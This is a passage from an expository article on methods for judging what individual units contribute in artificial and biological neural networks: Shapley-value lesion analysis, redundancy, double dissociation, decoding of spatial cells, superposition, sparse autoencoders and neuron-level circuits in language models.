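The sum runs over all *n*! orders of the *n* units. For each order, *S* is the set of units restored before *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the performance with only those units working, minus the performance with none. Interchangeable units receive equal values, and a unit that never affects performance receives zero. The values add up to the intact network's performance minus its performance with every unit ablated.

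In the ten-unit example, each unit is equally likely to return first, second or in any later position. The gains for the ten positions are 19.1, 6.9, 4.7, 3.5, 2.7, 2.1, 1.7, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0 points. Each unit's share is the average of these gains, 4.4 points, and the ten shares add up to the full 44 points.

Two units can be restored in only two orders. If either unit is enough, restoring the first adds 1 and restoring the second adds 0, so each unit's value, averaged over the two orders, is 0.5. If both are needed, the first adds 0 and the second adds 1, so the values are again 0.5. Perfect preemption gives the same result. If the backup, B, reaches only 0.7, A adds 1 when restored first and 0.3 when restored second, so its value is 0.65. B adds 0.7 when restored first and 0 when restored second, so its value is 0.35.

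The Shapley value alone therefore cannot distinguish units that can replace each other from units that only work together. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, also take the joint contribution of a pair and subtract what each unit contributes while the other is ablated. If either unit is enough, the result is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which indicates redundancy. If both are needed, it is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1, which indicates synergy. If each unit independently contributes half, it is 0.

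In *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* (2004), Keinan and colleagues introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which applies the Shapley value to lesion experiments. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, used it on published data from the worm *C. elegans*, which finds food by following chemicals. The data covered eight pairs of sensory neurons, which a laser could destroy in 256 combinations. Experimenters had measured only 31 of these, so Kaufman and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the rest. The model explained 65% to 80% of the variation in measured combinations left out of its training. One pair of neurons was the most important for all four chemicals analysed. Another had a negative value, meaning that on average the worms found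 the chemicals more successfully without it.

Fakhar and Hilgetag tested the method on an artificial network small enough to examine in full. The network played Space Invaders, with 12 numbers describing the screen as inputs and six actions as outputs. It averaged 337 points, against 148 for random play. When they silenced units one at a time, two inputs appeared to matter most and an output unit, unit 0, hardly at all, but the Shapley values ranked unit 0 first. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues had already concluded in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (2003) that single lesions are inadequate even for simple neuronal systems.

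The amount of computation required is the main obstacle to using the method on large networks. An exact calculation requires measuring performance with every possible set of units. Fakhar and Hilgetag instead estimated the values from 1,000 random orders, and used only 100 for the measure of pairs, which needs several Shapley calculations at once. With 1,000 units, even 1,000 orders would require about a million tests of a network. Neuroscientists use the method on larger systems. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* (2025), for example, divides the brain into 150 areas plus a remainder.

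Shapley values also average over networks that differ greatly from the intact one. In the ten-unit example, 43% of a unit's value comes from the case in which it is restored first and works alone, which never happens in normal operation. Fakhar and Hilgetag stress that a high value does not explain what a unit computes. It also does not show when the unit contributes. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* illustrates this limitation with an orchestra. A violinist's Shapley value may be small because the other string players can cover for the violinist's absence, but the value does not show which passages the violinist played.

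### Redundancy and degeneracy

In 1999 the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman proposed reserving the word "redundancy" for identical parts that perform the same function. They used "degeneracy" for structurally different parts that can perform the same function but may behave differently in other contexts. Identical parts can always replace each other, but degenerate parts may be able to do so only in some situations. If redundancy means only that more than one part can perform a function, degeneracy is one form of it.

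Tononi and his co-authors also measured redundancy by adding up the information that each part separately shares with the output, then subtracting the information that all the parts together share with it. If two units are perfect copies and each determines a yes-or-no output, each shares 1 bit with it and so do the two together, so the redundancy is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

*Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (2020) gives the example of lifting a cup. Either hand can do it, so someone with one injured hand can still lift it. The paper calls this degeneracy. It uses "redundancy" for inefficiency, such as using both hands where one would do. These definitions do not quite match the earlier ones, and the paper notes that researchers often confuse the two ideas.

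Whether parts are degenerate or exact copies affects how an experimenter should look for hidden contributions. If they are degenerate, a new task or a wider range of inputs can reveal what a single ablation missed. For example, injuring a right-handed person's right hand may not affect how they lift a cup but may greatly affect their handwriting. Mueller imagines a unit that detects geographical terms and another that detects political ones, both of which help a network predict the names of countries. The units look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions containing both kinds of term, but questions about rivers and questions about elections would separate them. No choice of inputs can separate exact copies, so the experimenter has to ablate them together.

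### Lashley's rats

Brain researchers faced these problems long before artificial networks existed. The psychologist Karl Lashley destroyed parts of the cortex in rats and measured how well they learned mazes. He concluded in 1929 that the amount of damage mattered and its location did not. These principles became known as mass action and equipotentiality. Both hold exactly for the ten-unit readout, because its accuracy depends only on how many units remain.

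Lashley and Wiley (1933), in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, collected correlations between lesion size and performance from earlier experiments. The correlation between lesion size and errors was 0.86 for learning a maze with eight dead ends, 0.65 with three, and 0.30 with one. But Lashley had found no sign of a relation between lesion size and pattern vision, and some functions seemed to depend in an all-or-nothing way on a particular area.

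The results also depended on when the rats learned the task. When they had learned to tell light from darkness before the operation, the size of the lesion in the visual area correlated with the damage to the habit at 0.72. When they learned it after the operation, the correlation was only 0.08. Evidently, a rat could learn the task without tissue it would otherwise have relied on. A network with fixed weights cannot relearn after ablation, so ablating it is more like testing a rat immediately after an operation.

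The maze results do not show that rats store a maze in a uniformly distributed code. Rats can find their way by sight, touch and smell, and a larger lesion is more likely to damage several specialised areas, so deficits would correlate with lesion size even if each area had a different function. Lashley and Wiley themselves suspected that the 1929 comparison of areas was too crude. It used few animals and overlapping groups, and the average difference of 13% between groups may have been real. Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, reanalysed the 1929 data on how well rats retained what they had learned before surgery, and found that damage to the parietal cortex caused deficits relatively independent of total lesion size, which counts against both principles.

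### Double dissociation

Damage that impairs one ability and spares another does not prove that different parts of the brain support them, since one ability may simply demand more of the same part. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a damaged knee, which can stop someone from running but still let them walk. To rule out this explanation, neuropsychologists look for a second patient with the opposite pattern, and the two patients together form a double dissociation. In the classic nineteenth-century example, which Medler (2004) describes, Paul Broca's patients could understand speech but not produce it, while Carl Wernicke's could speak but understood little.

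Even opposite patterns of impairment can come from different amounts of damage to one shared resource. Performance on one task may fall quickly and then level off, while performance on another holds up for longer and then collapses. A mildly damaged patient would then do better on the second task, and a severely damaged patient would do better on the first. But the mildly damaged patient should still do at least as well as the other patient on both tasks. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), gives an example that doesn't fit this explanation, because each patient did better than the other on one type of word. One read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while the other read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones.

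David Plaut reproduced this pattern in an artificial network in "Double Dissociation Without Modularity" (1995). The network read 40 words by converting spelling into meaning and meaning into sound, with no separate parts for abstract and concrete words. A set of "clean-up" units corrected an approximate meaning towards a known one. Removing connections between spelling and meaning mainly harmed abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly harmed concrete ones. Plaut had given concrete words more features of meaning. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that they could therefore make better use of the connections among meanings and depended less on the direct route from spelling. A researcher following the usual reasoning would have wrongly inferred a module for each kind of word.

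Bullinaria replies that Plaut damaged two places that have different functions, so the disagreement is partly over what to call a module. He also objects that in a small network, losing a single unit can sharply raise or lower performance on an item, and some of these changes look like double dissociations. In his simulations, these apparent dissociations disappeared as the network grew and its code became more distributed. He estimates that avoiding them can take tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of units needed for the task.

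Malharin and colleagues trained ten versions of a simpler network on 80 words, made ten copies of each version and damaged the copies at random. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning usually harmed abstract words more, but in some copies it harmed concrete words more. They count this as a double dissociation from damage to one place. The evidence is weaker than Plaut's, because a single copy of each kind was enough to meet their criterion. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* points out that a network with a single mechanism will produce apparent dissociations at the two ends of a bell curve of performance. Bullinaria's concern about size also applies, because each word switched on only three or four letter units and losing a few connections could make a large difference.

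Bullinaria nevertheless reports that damaging a fully distributed network produced a strong double dissociation between common words that break a rule and rare words that follow it. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation cannot, in general, reliably reveal the structure of the mind, though particular patterns of damage can still count against particular theories.

Double dissociation also doesn't solve the problem of redundancy, because it needs two lesions that each cause a deficit, and there may be no deficit if a backup covers for the damaged part. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes how redundancy undermined an older plan for mapping the brain. Researchers had hoped to combine lesions, which would identify the areas necessary for a task, with brain imaging, which would identify the sufficient ones. If different systems can produce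 the same behaviour, there may be no area that is both necessary and sufficient.

### When the ablation itself causes the damage

Redundancy makes useful parts look useless when they are ablated. An ablation can also make a part look more important than it is, by pushing activity outside its normal range and so disrupting the rest of the network.

Adding an eleventh unit to the ten-unit example shows how. Its activity is always 5, so it carries no information about grass, and the readout subtracts 5 from the total to compensate. If an experimenter sets this unit to its average, nothing changes. If the experimenter sets it to zero, the readout still subtracts 5, and every sum shifts towards "no grass". Accuracy is then

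½[Φ(5/√40) + Φ(15/√40)] = 88.8%,

where √40 is the standard deviation of the sum of the ten noisy units. The loss is 5.5 points, more than five times what the experimenter would see on removing a unit that detects grass. The network does need something to supply the constant 5, but the unit has told it nothing about the photograph.

Setting units to their averages avoids this problem but can cause another. Mueller gives an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in which the joint activity of two units always lies on a circle. The average of the points is the circle's centre, so setting both units to their averages gives later layers a combination of values that no real input produces, even though each value is ordinary by itself.

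Removing a part can also cause excessive activity elsewhere, which explains the odd results for unit 0 in the Space Invaders network. Fakhar and Hilgetag found that the most damaging single cut was to unit 0's connection to itself, yet removing unit 0 and all 11 of its connections did no harm. Unit 0 stood for "take no action". An input strongly activated it, and its connection to itself inhibited it. Without that connection, unit 0 became overactive and the network kept taking no action. Cutting the connection from the input as well restored normal play.

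In a simplified version, performance is 0 if the input connection is present and the restraining one is missing, and 1 otherwise. Removing only the restraining connection lowers performance from 1 to 0, and then removing the input connection restores it to 1. The Shapley values are +0.5 for the restraining connection and −0.5 for the input connection, the same signs that Fakhar and Hilgetag found in the full network. Neuroscientists call this recovery after a second lesion the Sprague effect. They first observed it in cats, and one theory is that the second lesion silences a region that the first had released from inhibition.

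An experimenter can check for such effects by recording the remaining units' activity after each ablation and comparing it with the normal range. In the Space Invaders network, the recordings showed that unit 0's activity rose until it overpowered the output for a useful action.

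## Evidence from decoding

Decoding a variable means training a probe, or readout, to recover it from a network's activity while the network's weights stay fixed. Neuroscientists apply the same method to brain recordings. A dispute over the brain cells that track an animal's location is largely about what successful decoding can prove.

### Place cells in networks that recognise objects

Some neurons in a rat's hippocampus and neighbouring areas respond to the rat's position or the direction it faces. A place cell fires mainly when the rat is in one part of its enclosure, a head-direction cell when it faces a particular way, and a border cell when it is near a wall. A grid cell fires at many spots that together form a hexagonal pattern. The discovery of place and grid cells won a Nobel Prize in 2014. Neuroscientists commonly regard these cells as the basis of an internal map.

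Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, proposed that such cells might turn up in any sufficiently complex system, including one that never navigates. They moved a simulated animal around a square area in a virtual laboratory, covering 289 locations in a 17 × 17 grid. At each location they recorded 24 views, 15 degrees apart, for a total of 6,936. They fed these views to trained and untrained (randomly weighted) versions of three networks designed to recognise objects in photographs: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

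For a given layer, they fitted a linear readout,

estimate = *Wh* + *b*,

where *h* is the list of activities and the fitting sets *W* and *b*. The readout estimated the animal's two coordinates, its heading and its distance to the nearest wall. To compare the networks, Luo and colleagues fitted the readout to views from 30% of the locations and tested it on the rest. They expressed errors in location as a share of the square's width. On that scale, someone who always guessed the centre of a square would be wrong by about 0.38 on average. Every network, trained or not, allowed much better estimates than guessing at random or always choosing the middle value.

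They then classified the units by criteria from neuroscience. A unit's place score depended on the number of compact areas in which it was active and how active it became there. For head direction, they drew an arrow along each of the 24 headings, with its length equal to the unit's average activity at that heading, and averaged the arrows. The arrows cancel if the unit responds equally to all headings, so a long average arrow indicates a directional unit. The border score compared activity near one wall with activity in the middle of the square, and a unit needed a score above 0.5 to count as a border unit.

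Many units met the criteria, and most responded to a mixture of location and direction. Untrained networks contained such units too. They can appear without training because what the animal sees depends on where it stands. For example, a unit that responds to a tall dark edge on the left will be active wherever in the room the animal has that view.

Luo and colleagues next ranked the units by each score, removed the highest-ranked ones and fitted the readout again. Accuracy hardly changed, even after they removed a large proportion of the top units, and removing the same number at random had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest weights in the original readout reduced accuracy more, though some decoding was still possible after many were removed. They concluded that the spatial units had no special role and that neuroscientists should stop sorting cells into intuitive types.

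### What a refitted readout tests

After each removal, Luo and colleagues fitted a new readout, which could use any remaining unit that carried the information. They call these removals "lesions" in a short conference version of the study, but after a lesion or an ablation, the rest of the system has to work with the connections it already has.

An extension of the ten noisy grass units from the discussion of redundancy shows how much difference this makes. Those ten, whose noise has a standard deviation of 2, are right 94.3% of the time. Now add 990 much worse units, with the same signal but independent noise of standard deviation 10. One of these alone is right only 54% of the time. The best linear readout gives more weight to less noisy units, and its accuracy is

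Φ(√(Σ 1/σᵢ²)),

where σᵢ is the noise of unit *i*. With all 1,000 units this comes to 99.98%. Without the ten best units, a refitted readout still reaches 99.92%. If the network's later layers read only those ten, however, disabling them would reduce the network to guessing.

Refitting also hides the damage an ablation can do by giving later layers values they were not trained on. If the readout is refitted, setting the constant eleventh unit of the earlier example to zero would not lower accuracy, because the new readout would no longer compensate for the unit's constant value.

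The experiment by Luo and colleagues therefore tests where information about location is available. It cannot test whether a network uses the spatial units to navigate, because these networks learned only to name objects and never had to navigate.

### A random fifth of a layer is often enough

Trained networks can spread information so widely that the choice of units to decode from barely matters. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues picked units at random from the second-to-last layer of an image network and trained a linear readout on them for a new task. With a random 20% of the 2,048 units in their ResNet-50's layer, or about 410, the readout came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy at sorting small photographs into the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Different random picks gave nearly the same result, so the redundancy was spread across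 the layer.

Their measure of this "diffused redundancy" is

DR = 1 − *f*/*n*,

where *n* is the number of units in the layer and *f* is the smallest number of randomly chosen units whose average accuracy reaches a set share of the full layer's accuracy. The following table gives the measure for a share of 90%. A value of 0.80 means that 80% of the units can go.

| Network | Units in the layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) | Pets (37 classes) |
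|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer S-16 | 384 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Decoding from the same ResNet-50 layer takes about 205 random units for CIFAR-10 but about 1,640 for flowers, so the layer's redundancy depends on the task.

To explain the redundancy, Nanda and colleagues compared random subsets of units with the directions along which the layer's activity varies most. Once a random subset held more than about 20% of the units, it supported the new tasks about as well as the same number of these directions. When they trained versions of ResNet-50 with narrower layers, the redundancy decreased, and a layer of only eight units needed more than 90% of them. Randomly switching units off during training and penalising correlated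 activity should both affect how widely a network spreads information, but they made almost no difference to the redundancy. Training on adversarially altered images increased it.

The spatial study's result is about what one would expect from layers this wide, whatever the spatial units do. VGG-16 has 4,096 units in its second-to-last layer, so removing a few hundred of any kind leaves plenty for a new readout.

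Average accuracy can hide losses on individual classes, though. Nanda and colleagues found that as they dropped units, the errors fell mainly on a few classes. If a readout's accuracy across 100 equally common classes drops from 80% to 78%, every class may have lost two points, or two classes may have gone from 100% to zero. In the second case, the dropped units were close to indispensable for those two classes.

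### Control tasks and untrained networks

A readout can succeed because the network has organised the information conveniently, or because the readout has learned the task itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to tell these apart in language models. For a readout that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs. "Cat" might always be a 3 and "run" always a 7. Nothing about the language explains these labels, so the readout can only memorise them. The measure is

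selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a large readout scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, while a small one scores 95% and 70%. The small readout is slightly less accurate on parts of speech, but it gives much better evidence about the network because it is less able to memorise labels.

In the virtual room, Luo and colleagues tested the readout at locations not used to train it, so memorising cannot explain its success. Thirty per cent of the locations supply about 2,080 views, while a readout from the second-to-last layer of VGG-16 has 4,096 weights for each variable, so such a readout could probably have fitted random labels on the training views. But random labels at new locations would be unpredictable, and a control task would score at chance.

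It does not exclude the possibility that the views themselves did most of the work. A network computes its activity *h* from the input *x*, so for any property *Z*,

*I*(*Z*; *h*) ≤ *I*(*Z*; *x*).

Training can preserve or discard the information the picture contains about the room, and can make that information easier or harder to extract, but cannot add to it.

Even random weights can make information easier to extract. Suppose a readout must tell whether two pixels, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, differ. No weighted sum of the two pixels can do this. But if a unit *u* is 1 when both pixels are 1 and 0 otherwise, the answer is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*u*. A large layer of random units contains many different combinations of pixels, from which a readout can often construct the one it needs. Nearby locations also have similar views and so produce similar activity, which lets a readout interpolate between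 the locations it was fitted on.

An untrained network of the same design has the same input, layers and readout, so the difference in decoding accuracy between the trained and untrained versions is what training has added. If a readout finds grass with 92% accuracy in the cow network and 90% in the untrained version, training added only two percentage points. Chance accuracy is far too low a baseline because it doesn't separate what the network learned from what was decodable before training. In the study by Luo and colleagues, location was easier to decode from the trained VGG-16 than from the untrained one, so learning to recognise objects helped, but much of the accuracy was already there without training.

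A structure that exists before learning can still be useful. *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development* (2026) reports recordings from rat pups in which groups of grid cells already had their characteristic joint activity ten days after birth, before the pups' eyes and ears had opened and before they had begun to explore. Evolution shaped how the pups' brains develop, so they are not random networks. Finding a representation in an untrained artificial network can show that training did not produce it, but does not show whether anything uses it.

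### The reviewers' objections

The journal eLife published *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* with three reviews and an editorial assessment that called the findings "important" and the direct evidence for the conclusion "incomplete".

Several objections concern whether the units resemble the brain's cells. Place and head-direction cells keep working in the dark, when a network that relies on views would have no useful input. If an experimenter moves a prominent landmark, a rat's head-direction cells shift together, including those for directions facing away from the landmark, so the cells cannot each be responding separately to what the rat sees. The network's border units often depended on heading too, which suggests they detected the view of a wall from a certain angle. Place units that did not depend on heading were the most convincing match, but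 they were a small minority.

Luo and colleagues tested only one virtual room, and the distinctive patterns on its walls may also have made decoding unusually easy. By contrast, *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* examined a network trained to navigate and compared its units across different environments. In that network, 22.9% of the units responded to the same region wherever the landmarks were, 6.4% responded near a landmark wherever it was, and 65.8% responded to combinations of region and landmark. Most units had mixed responses in this network too, but its purely spatial units had passed a stricter test.

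The third reviewer argued that decoding location from a large number of weakly tuned units is neither surprising nor a measure of spatial cognition. A better test would be to disable the tuned units in a network that navigates. The reviewer also pointed out that the evidence for place cells in the brain includes experiments that manipulate them, and that the term "place cell" describes an observed pattern of activity without specifying the cell's function.

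Luo and colleagues replied that they had proposed a null hypothesis, not a model of the brain. A null hypothesis here is a simple explanation that researchers should rule out before crediting a type of cell with a special role. If a network not trained for navigation contains units that pass the usual criteria, passing them is weak evidence of a spatial function. They planned to blur the images to match a rodent's eyesight, vary the room and test how the units respond when the environment changes.

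The null hypothesis works well as a warning about the criteria, but it does not support the word "superfluous" in the title. As the third reviewer noted, applying it to the brain would require showing that real cells are no more reliable or sharply tuned than the network's units. The study does not make that comparison. Another reviewer objected that fitting a readout to locations turns an object-recognition network into a spatial one. Luo and colleagues replied that locations could also be decoded from untrained networks, but they had fitted a readout to those networks too, so their reply does not separate the readout's contribution from the network's.

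### Whether grid cells answer a specific need

One reviewer asked about grid cells, which the analysis left out. They matter here because the leading explanation of them involves movement, and the networks in the virtual room received only separate still images.

Luo and colleagues cite work by Nayebi, a co-author of *Contravariance Theory*, and others on the medial entorhinal cortex, where grid cells are found. Most cells there fit none of the familiar types and are called "heterogeneous". Nayebi and colleagues first tested whether these cells were just noisy by predicting the responses of one animal's cells from those of the others, using recordings of 620 cells from 12 mice. The correlation exceeded 0.8 and was no lower for heterogeneous cells than for grid cells, so the heterogeneous cells' responses also follow a reliable pattern.

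They then trained networks on path integration, which is tracking your position by adding up your own movements. The best network predicted nearly all the explainable variation in the mouse cells, and in every design tested, trained networks predicted it better than untrained ones. But grid scores, which measure how grid-like each unit is, showed a different pattern. In most designs, their distribution was closer to the brain's in the untrained network than in the trained one. Counting grid-like units would therefore have been a poor way to measure what training achieved.

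Nayebi and colleagues also disabled units in two of the trained networks. Removing all the units with a grid score above 0.3, which made up 21% to 24% of a layer, reduced performance by at most a few per cent, and removing as many heterogeneous units had a similar effect. With looser definitions of a grid unit, one network depended slightly more on grid units and the other slightly more on heterogeneous ones. This comes closer to the test the third reviewer wanted, since these networks had to track their position. But because performance fell so little, redundancy may be masking the contribution of both groups.

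In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington argue that grid cells meet a specific need, path integration. Grid cells come in groups called modules. The cells in a module have patterns with the same spacing and orientation, but shifted relative to each other. A simplified module for a straight track has four cells, A to D, each active for 10 centimetres in turn before the sequence repeats. If B is active and the animal moves forward 10 centimetres, C must be active next, wherever the animal is on the track, so the same rule for updating the code works everywhere. A code built from views has no such rule, because the next view depends on the room.

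This argument concerns how easily a system can update its estimate of position. Decoding a still image tests only whether the position is available at one moment, so a code could do no better than other codes on that test and still suit the animal's task much better.

Dorrell and Whittington reviewed theories of which code would be best for a given job under given biological limits. They argue that grid cells do more than represent space efficiently. Requiring both efficiency and path integration yields a single module with properly aligned patterns. Also requiring the code to support nonlinear functions of position yields several modules. They also cite experiments in which disrupting grid cells impaired path integration.

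Reviewers thought that Dorrell and Whittington had overstated the experimental evidence. Isolating path integration in a rodent is difficult, and grid patterns weaken in large and three-dimensional spaces where animals still find their way. One reviewer added that modellers often adjust a network's settings until grid cells appear, which makes it hard to infer what grid cells are for. Dorrell and Whittington agreed to moderate their account of the experiments but kept their thesis. They replied that a model that works only for certain settings can still be useful if researchers say what those settings are.

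Training a network on path integration does not necessarily produce grid units. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes a network trained to reconstruct its position and integrate its path. The network developed place-like and boundary-tuned units but no grid-like ones, although the centres of its place fields clustered in a hexagonal arrangement. Grid units may be the best solution under the brain's particular constraints but not necessary in every solution.

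### From decodable to fundamental

Decoding is better at ruling a feature out than at establishing its importance. If a layer's activity carries no information about grass, later layers that read only that activity cannot use grass. The failure of one linear readout doesn't prove that the information is absent, because a weighted sum cannot extract some kinds of information, such as whether two pixels differ. Even when a readout succeeds, the network may not use the information, and Harding's account requires that use for representation. In the cow network, a readout might recover both the grass and the animal's shape, even though the network relies almost entirely on grass.

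Decoding comes closest to testing whether later learning can build on a representation. Nanda and colleagues trained a readout to recognise flowers from the features of a network that had learned other categories, which measured how well those features served a new task. Comparison with an untrained network of the same design would again show how much of that usefulness came from learning. But a readout trained on photographs of cows in meadows may itself rely on the grass. An experimenter can check this by testing the readout, without retraining it, on photographs of cows on a beach.

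## Evidence from reading single neurons

A researcher reads a single unit by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. If the inputs are all photographs of grass, the researcher might label it a grass unit and test the label on new photographs.

Many units cannot be interpreted this way. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, one unit responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Examples like this convinced much of the field that networks mix unrelated features in the same units, but several studies published in 2026 dispute this. Whether units mix features affects what an ablation can show. Disabling a unit that represents only grass tests whether the network relies on grass, but if the unit also represents telephones, disabling it disrupts both features.

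### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition would explain the cat-and-car unit, because a network that stores more features than it has units must let some of them overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks small enough to show when overlapping pays off. The input is a list *x* of *n* artificial features. Each feature has the value 0 with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* numbers, fewer than *n*, and then tries to restore it:

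*h* = *Wx*,  *x′* = ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*).

ReLU is the name of the common function that turns negative values into zero. Column *i* of *W* is the direction along which the network stores feature *i*, and *b* is a list of constants. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to minimise the loss

*L* = Σₓ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ)²,

where *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*.

Suppose there are five features and two dimensions. If the features are nearly always present, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and ignores the other three. If the features are rarely present, it stores all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

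If each arrow has length 1, *b* is zero, and only the first feature is present, with value 1, the network restores that feature as 1. The two neighbouring features, 72° away, each come out as cos 72° = 0.31, and the two further ones as cos 144° = −0.81. ReLU removes the negative values, so the squared error is 2 × 0.31² = 0.19. The pentagon therefore does better than a network that stored only two features, which would make no error on those two and an error of 1 on each of the other three, for an average of 0.6.

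Without ReLU, the negative values would count too and the pentagon's error would be 1.5. Shrinking the arrows could reduce that to 0.6 at best. Elhage and colleagues point out that a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

The pentagon fails when certain features coincide. If the first and third are both present, their arrows partly cancel. The network restores each of them as only 0.19, and restores the second feature, which is absent, as 0.62. When each feature is present in 5% of inputs, two or more coincide in only 2.3% of inputs, so such mistakes add little to the network's average error. If all five were usually present, the mistakes would be too frequent for the pentagon to work well.

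Elhage and colleagues describe this as a balance between the benefit of representing another feature and the interference it causes. As they varied sparsity and importance, the best solution changed abruptly, with a feature going from ignored to overlapping, or from overlapping to having a dimension to itself. They measured the share of a dimension each feature receives as

*D*ᵢ = |*W*ᵢ|² / Σⱼ(*Ŵ*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ)²,

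where *Ŵ*ᵢ is *W*ᵢ rescaled to length 1. In the pentagon each feature gets 1/2.5 = 2/5 of a dimension. In larger toy networks, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at values such as 1/2 for pairs of opposite arrows and 3/4 for tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this neat geometry was peculiar to the toy model, and thought it very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

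The experiment shows that overlapping directions can be the best way to store sparse features, but it doesn't show that units with their own ReLU will respond to unrelated things. No ReLU acts on *h*, so rotating the pentagon by any angle leaves the output unchanged, and nothing distinguishes the two numbers in *h* from other directions.

A polysemantic unit also does not prove superposition. An informal research note, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, lists other causes of polysemanticity. The simplest is that features lie at right angles to each other but not along the units. If two units have the activities *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, both respond to feature *a* and to feature *b*. But this is not superposition, because there are only two features in two dimensions, and half the sum of the activities gives *a* exactly, while half the difference gives *b*.

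### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is common, the cat-and-car unit has no single meaning to find, and researchers need to look for the overlapping directions instead. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), researchers at Anthropic concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. They and others turned to sparse autoencoders, second networks trained on the activity of the first. A typical one computes

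*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*h* − *c*) + *d*),

where *h* is the list of activities, *W*ₑ, *c* and *d* are learned, and *f* has many more entries than *h*. It then rebuilds *h* as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each entry of *f*. Training favours accurate reconstructions in which few entries are active at once. Applied to the pentagon, an ideal sparse autoencoder would take in two numbers and give back five, one for each feature.

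In practice, sparse autoencoders leave out much of the activity they are trained to reconstruct. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's activity at one layer with a leading sparse autoencoder's reconstruction usually reduces performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A clear description of a learned direction may therefore describe the autoencoder's approximation better than it describes the network.

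Despite those shortcomings, units are not always the better choice. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared units with principal components, the directions along which activity varies most, in the image network AlexNet. The principal components gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand, which the paper attributes to AlexNet's distributed representations. The superposition account also still had adherents in 2026, when Turner, Wu and Batson published *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. That paper starts from the premise that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context.

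### Circuits made of units

A transformer's units sit in blocks called MLPs. Each block computes its units' activities, mixes them and adds the result to the shared channel. Many comparisons between sparse autoencoders and units used the individual numbers in this mixed result, which are a poor substitute for units because no fixed function acts on each number separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the activities before mixing.

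They studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The athlete that the managers", for instance, it should prefer "like" to "likes". Their measure, *m*, is the difference between the scores the model gives the two verbs. They used 300 pairs of sentences to select a circuit, meaning a small set of units that produces the behaviour, and tested it on 40 other pairs. To test a circuit, they fixed units at their average activity:

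faithfulness = [*m*(only the circuit working) − *m*(none working)] / [*m*(all working) − *m*(none working)],

completeness = [*m*(all but the circuit working) − *m*(none working)] / [*m*(all working) − *m*(none working)].

A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, where lower is better. Completeness checks for redundancy. If units outside the circuit could do the same job, the model would still choose the right verb with the circuit disabled, and the completeness score would be well above 0.

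Using activities from before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method of estimating each unit's effect, about 200 of the model's units (it has 32 layers of 14,336) were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. These circuits were about as small as those built from a sparse autoencoder's directions.

The result shows how few units the behaviour needs, but not what else those units do. To investigate this, Arora and colleagues looked at questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method picked out 257 units for this question, and from these they chose by hand 23 whose automatically written descriptions were especially meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital.

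They then scaled each group's activity up or down. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state, and five of the six groups changed the answer in the expected way. The sixth, for the general idea of a state, did not change the top answer. A single unit from the group for saying a capital could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. Readable units therefore affected the answer, but the 23 were picked by hand, so they are weak evidence about the other 234.

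### The cat, the car and the dogs

Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped discover the evidence that made superposition popular. Cammarata argues in an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), that the discoverers misread that evidence.

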